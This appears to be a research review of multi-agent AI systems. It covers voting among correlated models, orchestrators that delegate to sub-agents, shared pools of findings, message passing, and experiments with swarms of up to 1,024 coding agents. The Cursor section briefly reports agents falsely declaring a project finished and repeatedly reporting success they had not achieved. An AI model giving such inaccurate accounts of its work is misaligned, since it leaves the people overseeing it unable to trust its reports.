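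Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor vote to these shared errors. Unequal ability must explain some of it too, because the weakest voter scored only 57.7 percent and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The vote still scored almost ten points higher than the average member, which scored 74.6 percent. Problems with the questions also caused some joint failures. Two of the ten hardest asked about a government resolution that the models had not received, and another had an answer option that contradicted itself.

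### Mixing model families

Using different models is the best-supported remedy, although it helps less than one might expect. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 accept-or-reject verdicts from 28 models on facts, mathematical solutions, programs and common misconceptions. They assumed that each verdict results from a hidden score and estimated the latent correlation, which measures how closely two voters' scores move together. This is usually higher than the correlation between the voters' records of right and wrong verdicts, so it shouldn't be used in the formula for the effective number.

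Repeated samples from one model had a median latent correlation of 1.00, and open models from different families averaged about 0.6. If *r* is the latent correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the error of an infinitely large majority is

Φ(−Φ^(−1)(*p*) / √*r*)

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit for ensembles of language models. If each voter is right 80 percent of the time and the latent correlation between voters is 0.6, the ensemble's error can't fall below about 14 percent, compared with 20 percent for one voter. At a correlation of 1, the error stays at 20 percent.

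The benefit of mixing different models depends on how similar they are in ability. Chen tried every group of three from a pool of 15 models. On average, the group's vote scored 2 points below its best member on an easy mixture of questions and 10 points below on a harder set. Among models of similar accuracy, three different ones beat three samples of the best one by an average of 2.7 points. This advantage appeared in all 60 ways of splitting the data, but it fell to 2 points on MATH-500, where it could have been due to chance.

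In that matched group, the error correlation was 0.42 between models and 0.80 between samples of one model. These values limit the effective number of voters to 2.4 and 1.25, so even an unlimited number of equally varied models would add little more than one independent voter compared with sampling one model. Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar gain when they combined Qwen, Llama and Ministral models. The limit rose from 1.2 to 1.9 effective agents on MMLU-Hard and from 1.8 to 2.9 on GSM-Hard. Because *β* stayed near zero, combining models raised the ceiling without removing it, although their abstract describes the result as escaping the hard ceiling.

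Results conflict on whether mixing models gives better estimates than using the best one. In September, a team of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights had an error 26 percent below its average member's and beat its best member. In November, Fortuna and Bertalanič compared 4,928 mixtures of up to five models with single-model teams. Mixing usually reduced the error by about 6 percent relative to the members' single-model teams, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. The November test is the better guide for someone who can use any of the models, since the September team left out the strongest ones.

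Mixing models can also stop helping when most threads run the same one. If 9,000 of 10,000 threads run one model, that model's answers decide nearly every vote. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, recommends voting within each model family first and then giving each family one vote. According to its analysis, this helps when families differ in size and each is right more often than not.

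### Varying prompts, training and information

Giving copies different instructions is easier than finding different models, but the evidence that it helps is weak. Nitarach told some threads to try small cases first, others to work backwards, and others to classify the problem before solving it. Three mixtures of these strategies solved 40, 40 and 38 problems. Identical prompts averaged 39.3, and their scores typically varied by 1.7 between runs. When all eight threads were told to start with code, they solved 41 problems once, then 38 and 34. Replacing gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b lowered the score by eight problems, far more than any choice of prompt raised it.

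Nitarach argues that different prompts could not have helped because the threads' errors were already uncorrelated or negatively correlated. That measurement is no evidence either way, because its formula always gives −1/(*N* − 1) for a split vote among *N* threads. The scores are better evidence, but each mixture was run too few times to rule out a gain of about one problem.

Different starting points may help a little with estimates. In the November study, giving each of five models a different template for breaking a quantity into factors reduced the team's error by 4.6 percent, but the result was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the six kinds of prompt tested. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's outputs more varied, changed the error of a team of ten by about 1 percent at most.

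Training affects variety more strongly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares models by how much a vote among 16 answers improves on a single answer. On GSM8K, the gain was 24 percent for a base model but 0.4 percent for a version trained to reason, which may also have had less room to improve. Two models that both scored about 49 percent on algebra problems allow a fairer comparison. The one whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15 percent from voting, and the other gained 7 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, voting made every model worse.

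Developers might keep more of this variety by stopping reinforcement learning earlier. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that first-attempt accuracy on new problems mostly levels off after a few passes through the training problems, while further training reduces the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts. Other researchers try to prevent the narrowing directly, as in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026).

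More varied answers don't guarantee a more accurate vote. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of one Qwen model from 0.2 to 1.0, coverage with 30 threads rose by 8 to 14 points on three question sets, but the vote's accuracy hardly changed. Most of the extra answers were wrong. For a vote to improve, the correct answer has to become the most common one on questions where a wrong answer used to win. With a reliable verifier, the correct answer only has to appear once, so training for variety should help verified search more than voting.

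Giving threads different information is the least tested of these remedies. The November study added a table of reference values to the prompts, along with a calculator, and the estimates got worse. But every thread received the same table, and its values weren't chosen for the specific question. Fortuna and Bertalanič list looking up facts for each question and reasoning for longer as untested approaches.

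Giving threads access to outside evidence is likely to help more than giving them new prompts. The Colombian law models could not have recovered the text of a resolution that none of them had seen by voting, but one thread with the document could have answered from it. If all the threads read the same misleading document, however, they would share a new error. The gain depends on threads consulting different sources or running different experiments, and on combining their results so that a hundred threads without the evidence don't outvote the one that found it.

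## How a task is divided among agents

With repeated attempts and voting, every thread works on the same problem, but agents can also divide a problem and each do a different part. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task, hands the parts to sub-agents and combines their results. Whether dividing the work helps depends mostly on the task. In a large controlled comparison, teams of agents did 81 percent better than a single agent on one kind of work and 70 percent worse on another.

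### What an orchestrator does

Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives the example of a request for a 100-page literature review based on 40 social psychology papers. The orchestrator first decides what the finished document must contain, then looks for parts that don't depend on each other. If a chapter on conformity and a chapter on memory draw on different papers, two sub-agents can write them at the same time, but a conclusion that compares the chapters has to wait until both are finished.

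Each sub-agent starts with an empty context and receives only the orchestrator's brief. A good brief includes the goal, the sources, the format of the answer and the neighbouring topics other agents are covering. The sub-agents then work simultaneously and send back their conclusions, not everything they read. The orchestrator compares these with its plan. If a paper is missing, or two chapters give conflicting accounts of the same experiment, it creates another task to fix the problem. Finally, it combines the parts into one document.

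Ordinary program code can enforce some of this routine. In the research system that *ArcticSwarm* (2026) describes, the orchestrator can create tasks, wait for them and use a shared message board, but it has no search tool. The code allows at most 16 sub-agents per question, requires a minimum number of reviews and limits how much repair work the orchestrator can order. The orchestrator can't send its report until the code unlocks the tool for doing so. Sub-agents have no permanent roles. The code changes their instructions and tools for each assignment, so the same sub-agent may browse the web on one and review another sub-agent's findings on the next.

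### A literature review and a timetable

A literature review divides well because an agent can read one paper without knowing what is in the others. Suppose a review covers 40 papers of 10,000 tokens each. That is 400,000 tokens, more than many models can hold in one context. If ten sub-agents read four papers each, each sub-agent has 40,000 tokens to read. If each sub-agent then returns a 1,000-token summary, the orchestrator has 10,000 tokens to read. A mistake about one paper usually spoils only one passage of the review. The main risk is losing a connection between two papers read by different sub-agents because neither summary mentions it.

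A school timetable is much harder to divide. Suppose ten classes each need one hour a week in the only laboratory, which is free for exactly ten hours. An agent that plans all the classes together can give each one the next free hour. If ten sub-agents each plan one class and choose an hour at random, they avoid a clash only about once in 2,800 attempts. Copies of one model would probably do worse, since they tend to choose the same hours.

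The orchestrator could repair the clashes, but moving a chemistry class may put its teacher in two places at once, and moving the teacher's other class may leave pupils without a room. Each correction can undo another agent's work. To avoid this, an agent needs to see all the constraints at once, which it can't do when the task is divided.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, measured how much the type of task matters. They tested 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising the agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Besides a single agent, they tried four kinds of team:

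- independent teams, whose answers a program simply joined together without comparing them;
- centralised teams, which had an orchestrator;
- decentralised teams, whose members debated with each other;
- hybrid teams, which had an orchestrator and also let members talk to each other.

The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each set of tasks and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

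| Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The gain of 80.8 percent on financial analysis came from centralised teams. A single agent worked through the news, company filings and other sources one after another and covered none of them in depth. In the team, one sub-agent studied regulation and news, another studied the filings, and a third studied the effects on operations. The orchestrator combined their findings.

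The 70 percent loss occurred with independent teams in Minecraft, where an agent has to craft objects from the materials it holds. A single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, one to check the inventory and one to craft the wall. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything useful. Some of the loss therefore came from dividing work that was too small to divide, which an orchestrator could have avoided if it had been free to do the job itself.

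The change averaged −0.3 percent across all tasks and kinds of team, because Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total amount of computing. Each attempt used an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens, or about 3,600 words. Team members had to share that budget and spend part of it on messages. Centralised teams took an average of 27.7 turns, compared with 7.2 for a single agent, so their average turn was about 170 tokens long instead of about 670.

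The experiment therefore shows when it helps to split a fixed budget, but provides little evidence about the effect of increasing one. An operator with thousands of spare threads usually increases the budget. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Claude Research, in which a lead agent directs several others, did 90.2 percent better than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test while using 3.75 times as many tokens. Epoch AI attributes many such gains to the extra tokens, and argues that one agent could not use as many productively in a single context. A fair comparison would give the single agent the same number of tokens.

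The financial result meets one condition of reading 3, because the team and the single agent had equal budgets. But 4,800 tokens is very small by 2026 standards, and the experiment doesn't rule out that a single agent would have caught up with a larger budget.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time, adding agents improves results little or makes them worse. There is less left to gain, while coordination takes as much work as before. This held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set for bug fixing and command-line work. However, the statistical effect behind it was no longer significant after correcting for the number of effects tested, and the data cover only six task sets, so the 45 percent figure is best treated as a rule of thumb.

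Their most quoted result is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams, where the orchestrator checks the work. These figures estimate, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers the teams gave. Independent teams failed on 63 percent of tasks and single agents on 53 percent, so independent teams failed about 1.2 times as often. Centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. Central checking did help, but it reduced failures by much less than the gap between 17.2 and 4.4 would imply.

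To predict which team would suit a new task, Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model of success rates. It explained 37 percent of the variance in configurations left out of the fit. A version that used only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36 percent, so detailed measures of coordination added almost nothing to these predictions. The full model did, however, pick the best way of organising the agents for 87 percent of the left-out configurations, against 20 percent for a random choice. Those configurations came from the same six sets of tasks as the ones used in the fit. The largest team had nine agents, so extending the results to thousands would be guesswork.

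### Splitting a million steps into single decisions

An orchestrator normally gives each sub-agent a substantial job. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that instead gives each agent a single decision. The researchers tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

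Each agent in MAKER receives the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which the system passes to the next agent. No agent has to read a long history of earlier moves, which can confuse a model even when it fits in the context window.

Several agents vote on every move. The system keeps asking for votes until one answer is *k* votes ahead of any other. Let *p* be the chance that a vote is right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes agree with each other. Now take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains some number *c* of wrong votes and *c* + *k* right ones, so its probability is

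*p*^(*c* + *k*) × (1 − *p*)^*c*

Changing every right vote to a wrong one, and every wrong vote to a right one, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. Its probability is

*p*^*c* × (1 − *p*)^(*c* + *k*)

Dividing the second expression by the first leaves ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*, whatever the value of *c*. Every winning sequence has exactly one such mirror image, so this is also the ratio between the chance that the vote goes wrong and the chance that it goes right. When the ratio is small, it is almost equal to the error rate per step:

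error per step ≈ ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*

The chance of completing *s* steps without a single error is then

(1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)^(−*s*)

If each vote is right 99 percent of the time, (1 − *p*)/*p* is 1/99, and the formulas give the following results for a task of a million steps.

| Lead required, *k* | Average votes per step | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10,000 | practically zero |
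| 2 | 2.0 | 102 | practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising *k*, the required lead in votes, from 3 to 4 requires a third more votes and almost triples the chance of a perfect run. Each further increase of one in *k* allows a task 99 times as long at the same reliability, so *k* grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. It got roughly 1 in 1,000 moves wrong. At that error rate, the formula gives a success rate of about 99.9 percent when *k* is 3. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

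The voting depends on the pieces being very small. If each agent had to make 1,000 moves in a row and got each move right 99 percent of the time, only about 1 answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. Nearly all the wrong answers would differ from one another, so the system would need an enormous number of answers before any one of them built up a lead.

The formula also assumes that every step is equally easy, but on a few moves the model erred far more often than usual for no apparent reason, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time. If the model had usually given the same wrong answer on even one of the million moves, the run would probably have failed. *On the Reliability of Networks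 of AI Agents* (2026) includes MAKER in a general theory in which cross-checking each step keeps errors near zero along a very long chain. But the theory requires checks that never approve a false result, which voting can't guarantee.

MAKER needs a task whose steps somebody already knows. Every agent had the winning strategy in its instructions, the current position contained all the information it needed, and the system could tell whether two votes agreed by checking for an exact match. In research, the main difficulty is often finding out what the steps are. Two good ideas for the next step may be worded differently, so an exact comparison would count them as rivals, and even flawless voting on each step would not fix a bad plan. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary from the company where most of the researchers work, says MAKER executed a known plan and names planning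 as the next target. In early experiments on multiplying large numbers, Meyerson and colleagues had agents propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals, with results the researchers call promising.

They also describe the puzzle result as a "multi-agent advantage", a solution that a single-agent system can't reach. That would support reading 3 only if the single agent had to work in one continuous context. An agent that cleared its context after each move, and answered each step several times before going on, could do everything MAKER does. Thousands of simultaneous threads wouldn't speed MAKER up much, because each move depends on the one before and only the handful of votes on the current move can run at the same time.

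### Training models to delegate

In most early systems, people wrote the rules for dividing work. Anthropic's instructions for Claude Research specified the roles of particular agents and how many to start for a given kind of question. In August 2025, Epoch AI argued that developers would soon replace such rules with training. It compared the rules to the phrase "let's think step by step", which users added to their prompts until developers trained models to reason without it. A trained model could decide how many agents a task needs and how to resolve conflicts between them. Epoch AI also expects most economically relevant tasks to divide into parts that need little shared context, though it acknowledges that the actual proportion is unknown.

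Five months later, Moonshot released an example with its Kimi K2.5 model: Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator creates up to 100 sub-agents and decides what each of them does. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report, explains how the company trained only the orchestrator, by reinforcement learning, and used fixed copies of earlier versions of the model as sub-agents. Keeping the sub-agents fixed makes it easier to learn which plans work, because when a team fails, it is hard to tell whether the plan or one of the sub-agents was at fault.

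Moonshot rewarded the orchestrator according to a sum of three terms:

*r* = *w*₁ × *r*_parallel + *w*₂ × *r*_finish + *r*_result

Here *r*_result measures the quality of the final answer, and the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ shrink to zero during training. *r*_parallel rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents. Without it, training can settle into "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator does everything through a single agent. But the orchestrator can earn *r*_parallel by starting dozens of agents with nothing useful to do, so *r*_finish rewards it for sub-tasks that the agents complete.

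The company also limited "critical steps", a measure of how long a run takes. For each stage, this measure adds the orchestrator's own steps to those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. Splitting the longest job into two 20-step halves reduces the count to 21, but splitting either of the shorter jobs leaves it at 41. The training tasks included broad searches and large collections of documents that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, but the prompts never told the orchestrator to use several agents.

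On WideSearch, a test of gathering many facts from the web, the swarm reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, with the largest speed-up at the highest level. The speed-up is far smaller than the number of sub-agents available because the swarm must still wait for the orchestrator's own steps and the slowest sub-agent, a limit that Amdahl's law describes. This is good evidence for reading 1.

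The swarm also scored higher than a single agent, with 79.0 percent against 72.7 on WideSearch and 78.4 against 60.6 on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. A single agent that discarded its accumulated context whenever it grew too long scored 74.9 percent on BrowseComp, so fresh contexts alone can account for about 14 of the 18 points, though Moonshot presents the swarm's gains as a qualitative improvement in capability. The step limits also differed. According to Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the orchestrator could take 15 steps on BrowseComp and each sub-agent 100.

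A better model later raised the BrowseComp score by more than the swarm had. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports a score of 90.4 percent for its July 2026 model, with a context window of a million tokens and no mention of a swarm. For questions like these, a larger window can apparently replace much of the benefit of dividing the work.

Moonshot has nevertheless kept enlarging its swarms. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the maximum to 300 sub-agents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*. Kimi K3 now runs the service. In one demonstration, 300 sub-agents searched for the leading creators in 100 YouTube niches. Outsiders can't easily reproduce the training behind these systems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found no other company that had publicly disclosed training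 an orchestrator this way, and noted that Moonshot left out details of the data and the optimiser.

Training a model to delegate also doesn't guarantee that it will delegate well in a different setup. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks. The orchestrators could not use tools or answer the tasks themselves, and all of them chose sub-agents from the same pool of models. Kimi K2.5 kept the most sub-agents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.5, and Kimi came ninth with 32.8. Moonshot had trained Kimi to delegate in the company's own software, with copies of its own model as workers, so the skill may not transfer well to a different team.

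Claude Haiku 4.5's average score on the test rose from 23.8 when it worked alone to 33.1 when it orchestrated a team, though the sub-agents could be other models and the budgets weren't equal. On questions about collections of more than 24 documents, its score rose from 16.1 to 40.4. On downloading batches of files, its score fell from 40.1 to 34.3, possibly because the work was divided poorly, even though files are easy to share out.

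Gao and colleagues also had a language model grade how well each orchestrator split tasks, briefed sub-agents and combined results. Combining results received the lowest grades, especially for long reports and broad web searches, probably because sub-agents return conclusions without the work behind them. When two conclusions conflict, the orchestrator can't tell which is right unless it asks for the evidence or has another agent repeat the work.

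## How threads share results and are organised

An orchestrator's context can't hold everything its sub-agents read and wrote, so every team has to choose what its threads pass on and to whom. This choice gets harder as the team grows, and it also matters for reading 3, which requires threads to use one another's results.

### What communication costs

The number of pairs in a group grows with the square of its size. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 10,000 agents, the number OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem, form about 50 million. Each message also takes up space in the context of every agent that reads it. If 10,000 agents each sent a 100-token note to all the others, every agent would have to read a million tokens, enough to fill the context window of Kimi K3.

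A hierarchy reduces how much agents have to read. If each manager reads reports from ten agents and writes one summary for its own manager, 10,000 workers need 1,111 managers on four levels. With 100-token reports, no manager reads more than 1,000 tokens per round. But every summary leaves something out. If each report or summary has a 90 percent chance of keeping a given detail, a worker's discovery has a 66 percent chance of reaching the top manager, after passing through four of them, and a 43 percent chance of reaching a worker in another branch, after passing through eight.

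With a shared store of findings, each agent writes a note once and the others search for what they need. An agent that reads the 20 most relevant notes uses 2,000 tokens, no matter how many agents contribute. But an agent may not know what to search for, and a wrong note can mislead everyone who finds it.

Human organisations spend time on meetings because an hour of talk can prevent weeks of misdirected work. For agents, however, passing on context takes about as much work as acting on it, according to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). An agent may therefore do better to finish a small job itself than to explain it to another.

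### Pooling conclusions on one problem

Threads that attempt the same problem can share results in rounds. *PaCoRe* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights to do this. In the largest setting, 32 threads first attempt the problem independently. A program keeps each thread's final conclusion and discards the reasoning. Four new threads then read the problem and all 32 conclusions, and each writes its own solution. A final thread reads those four solutions and gives the answer.

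The threads write about 1.8 million tokens in total, but no thread has to hold more than the problem, the conclusions passed to it and its own reasoning. This compression is essential, because when Hu and colleagues passed on the full reasoning instead, accuracy fell as they added attempts, and the context window limited how many they could add.

The model had to learn to use the other threads' conclusions. An ordinary reasoning model often ignores them and solves the problem from scratch, which Hu and colleagues call "reasoning solipsism". On problems with short answers, it may instead copy the most common one. Hu and colleagues trained the model by reinforcement learning on cases where most of the conclusions were wrong, so copying the majority seldom earned a reward.

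The table compares the result with a majority vote on HMMT 2025, a set of problems from a student mathematics competition.

| Method | Threads | Tokens per problem | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 48,000 | 75.4% |
| Majority vote | 16 | 773,000 | 85.9% |
| Majority vote | 256 | 12.4 million | 84.7% |
| PaCoRe | 4, then 1 | 243,000 | 88.1% |
| PaCoRe | 16, then 1 | 869,000 | 92.9% |
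| PaCoRe | 32, then 4, then 1 | 1.8 million | 94.5% |

Sharing conclusions beat a vote among 256 threads by almost 10 points and used a seventh of the tokens. Some of the lead may come from the extra training, because the voting threads used the model from before that training. GPT-5, a stronger model, scored 93.2 percent with about 16,000 tokens per problem, roughly a hundredth of what PaCoRe used at its largest setting.

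On Apex, a set of much harder problems, the starting model solved nothing, either alone or with a vote of 256, while PaCoRe solved 2.3 percent. Reading 3 predicts this kind of result, since threads that used one another's conclusions solved problems on which fresh threads had failed. As with MAKER, though, one agent working through the attempts in turn could do the same, so simultaneous threads only save time. Hu and colleagues also tested a chain in which each attempt read only the conclusion before it. With the same total number of attempts, the chain did worse than PaCoRe, so the benefit seems to come from comparing many fresh starts.

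During training, the model also became more likely to find the right answer when every conclusion it read was wrong. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model assembles a solution from partly correct work. The improvement could also come from the model getting better at solving the problem from scratch.

A later experiment shows how hard it is to tell whether a model has used the shared reasoning or just solved the problem again. In *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a small set of extra weights on the threads' full reasoning, so that the model could answer without reading it all in a long shared context. On problems where all eight attempts were wrong, the adapted model solved far more than models that had to read the attempts as text, but scored 4.5 points below the same 4-billion-weight model starting from scratch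 with up to 16,000 tokens of thinking. When up to three of the eight attempts were right, it scored 10 points above the model starting from scratch, which is better evidence that the shared reasoning helped.

### A common pool of findings

Threads can also share discoveries while they are still working. In *Share More, Search Less*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) followed 64 isolated threads on competition problems and found that the threads increasingly rediscovered facts that others had found. In a preliminary test, the researchers collected these findings, removed duplicates and gave them to new threads at the start. The number of tokens fell from 26,714 to about 12,000. This overstates the practical saving, because it leaves out the tokens that earlier threads used to produce the findings.

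The full method builds the pool during the search. Every 2,048 tokens, the model extracts short notes from each thread, such as intermediate results and counterexamples. A program discards any note that closely resembles an existing one and shows the pool to all the threads, which also keep their own reasoning. For a given waiting time, this was more accurate than running isolated threads across a range of team sizes.

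The timing of sharing affects how accurate the threads are. They work alone at first and start sharing once the rate of new findings has dropped below 40 percent of its initial level. With this timing, individual threads were right 58 percent of the time on one set of problems, compared with 53 percent when sharing began almost immediately and 54 percent when it began later, at 30 percent of the initial rate. Early sharing probably steers all the threads in the same direction before they have explored others, which makes their errors more alike.

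### Messages between neighbours

A common pool sends everything to everyone, although many tasks need only local exchange. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Message Passing Enables Efficient Reasoning*, let a thread start others, send a message to particular threads, wait for a reply or stop. They compare the largest context that any thread needs under three arrangements. Suppose a task takes *T* rounds with *N* pieces of work in each, every piece depends on results from *k* others, and a message has *M* tokens. Apart from constant factors, the context grows as follows:

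- *T* × *N* × *k* × *M* for a single thread, which does all the work itself;
- *T* × *N* × *M* for a parent thread that starts new workers each round and collects every result;
- *T* × *k* × *M* for lasting workers that write directly to the ones that need their results.

With 10 rounds, 1,000 pieces of work, 10 neighbours and 100-token messages, these come to 10 million, 1 million and 10,000 tokens. In the last arrangement, the context size doesn't depend on the number of threads, so a team can keep growing as long as each member needs results from only a few others.

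Liu and colleagues tested this on Sudoku with one thread per square. When a thread works out its number, it sends it only to the squares in its row, column and block, which in a 25 × 25 puzzle means 64 of the 625 squares. On ordinary 9 × 9 puzzles, this method took 15 seconds, compared with 60 seconds when a parent collected every result. A model with 0.6 billion weights solved 72 percent of the 25 × 25 puzzles, while GPT-5 Pro solved 4 of 20 without tools. The small model had been trained on a fixed method for this kind of puzzle, so the comparison is weak evidence about general ability.

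Messages also let a team stop early. In a search for values that satisfy a logical formula, the first thread to find a solution notifies its parent, which stops the others instead of waiting for the slowest.

The savings were smaller on 503 questions about long documents, for which the models had no special training. Workers each read one part, and the parent could ask any of them for details later. This setup was 1.7 times as fast as a system of temporary workers with one Qwen model and 2.2 times as fast with a newer one. Accuracy rose from 29.7 to 37.8 percent with the older model and stayed at about 47 percent overall with the newer one. However, the newer model's accuracy on questions about collections of code fell from 52 to 28 percent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it is much harder for a thread to identify which others to contact in open-ended work.

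### Hundreds of agents building a browser

Large software projects are open-ended in this way. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes how Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, ran hundreds of agents for about a week to build a web browser from scratch. The agents wrote over a million lines of code.

Cursor's first team of agents had no leader. The agents recorded their tasks in a shared file, and each had to lock the file before changing it so that two agents couldn't take the same task. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, which slowed 20 agents to the output of two or three. A version without locks was more reliable, but the agents still avoided difficult work in favour of small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project.

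The company then tried several hierarchies, as Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases*. One had to wait for its slowest worker. In the next, a single lead agent planned, assigned, reviewed and merged all the work, but it began to stop at random and declare the project finished too early. The final design is a tree in which a planner that writes no code divides the project among sub-planners, which can divide their parts further. Workers don't communicate with one another. Each changes its own copy of the code, then sends one report to the planner that ordered the work, including any concerns and unexpected findings.

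Two attempts at central quality control slowed Cursor's project. In one, an agent checked and merged everyone's changes, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Cursor removed it. In the other, every change had to be free of errors, so one small mistake could stop all the work while many agents rushed to fix it and got in each other's way. The work went faster when Cursor tolerated a small, steady number of errors and left them for later agents to fix.

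At its peak, the tree made about 1,000 changes an hour. Willison, who interviewed Lin, reports that about 2,000 agents were then running at once, some 300 to a machine, and that the project had nearly 30,000 recorded changes. Spread over a week, that averages about 180 an hour. The machines were sometimes the bottleneck, because hundreds of agents compiling one large program overloaded the disks. A later run that split the program into separate parts worked several times faster.

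Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, wrote that the browser "kind of works", and Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, describes the project as buggy, incomplete and expensive. Lin had first tried a single agent, which lost track of the task and kept reporting success. That agent used a different model and didn't have a comparable budget, so the comparison can't show how much the extra agents added. Cursor's experience is still evidence about which kinds of organisation work.

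### From one agent to 1,024

*Agensh* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, September 2026) reported a controlled test of team size. Teams of different sizes each had six hours to rebuild a program using the same model, GPT-5.6-sol. The agents could run the original program but not read its code, and they had no internet access. Hidden tests measured how much of the original's behaviour the copy reproduced. The experiment used the five hardest of the 200 programs in the ProgramBench benchmark: the video tool FFmpeg, the molecular simulator gromacs, the document converter pandoc, the PHP programming language and the code indexer ctags.

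Agensh has no orchestrator. Every agent receives the same instructions, apart from its own name, and repeats the same cycle:

1. It runs the original program to find behaviour that the copy lacks.
2. It announces on a shared board which part it will take.
3. It writes the code and compares the copy with the original.
4. It merges its work into the common version, resolves any conflicts and posts a short summary.

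The agents keep their code in Git, a system that records every change and detects conflicting edits. They use direct messages for urgent matters, such as two agents claiming the same part. The board holds confirmed facts, failed ideas and current claims. Most notes are limited to 100 characters, or roughly 25 tokens, because each one goes to every other agent. If 1,024 agents each posted ten such notes in an hour, every agent would receive about 250,000 tokens, nearly as much as its context could hold.

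| Agents | Tests passed, mean of five programs | Gain per added agent | Tests passed, pandoc | Gain per added agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | – | 33.9% | – |
| 8 | 20.7% | 0.20 points | – | – |
| 32 | 26.5% | 0.24 points | – | – |
| 128 | 28.8% | 0.02 points | 50.9% | 0.13 points |
| 1,024 | – | – | 55.1% | 0.005 points |

With 128 agents, the mean score was about 1.5 times that of a single agent. Agents beyond the first 32 each added about a tenth as much as the first 32 did. On pandoc, going from 1 to 128 agents added 17 points, and going from 128 to 1,024 added another 4.1.

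The largest team did slightly less work than its size suggests, because Zhan and colleagues started the agents one by one, and the last of the 1,024 joined after about an hour and three quarters. On this schedule, the team of 128 worked for about 700 agent-hours and the team of 1,024 for about 4,800. Each additional point took about 40 agent-hours when going from one agent to 128, and about 1,000 when going from 128 to 1,024. Some of this increase may come from the tests rather than the organisation, since agents probably reproduce the easiest behaviour first.

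Larger teams were faster. On pandoc, the team of 128 had passed 30 percent of the tests after 30 minutes, when only about half its members had started. The team of 32 needed 60 minutes, the team of 8 needed 90, and the single agent was still below 30 percent after two hours. This is strong evidence for reading 1. Zhan and colleagues also claim that adding agents can "expand the frontier of general intelligence", which is closer to reading 3, but the single agent stopped after six hours, so nobody knows what it would have achieved in 700 hours.

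Larger teams also cooperated in more elaborate ways. In the team of eight, agents agreed on how their parts would connect and then worked separately. In the team of 32, one agent found an error in a change that others had approved, and those agents withdrew their approval until the change's author had fixed it. In the team of 128, agents chose reviewers by their past experience and reused a procedure that two of them had developed for merging code. The team of 1,024 had several agents who specialised in merging, so a worker could ask more than one and use whichever answered first. Zhan and colleagues call this cooperation self-organised, although the instructions specified the work cycle and the tools.

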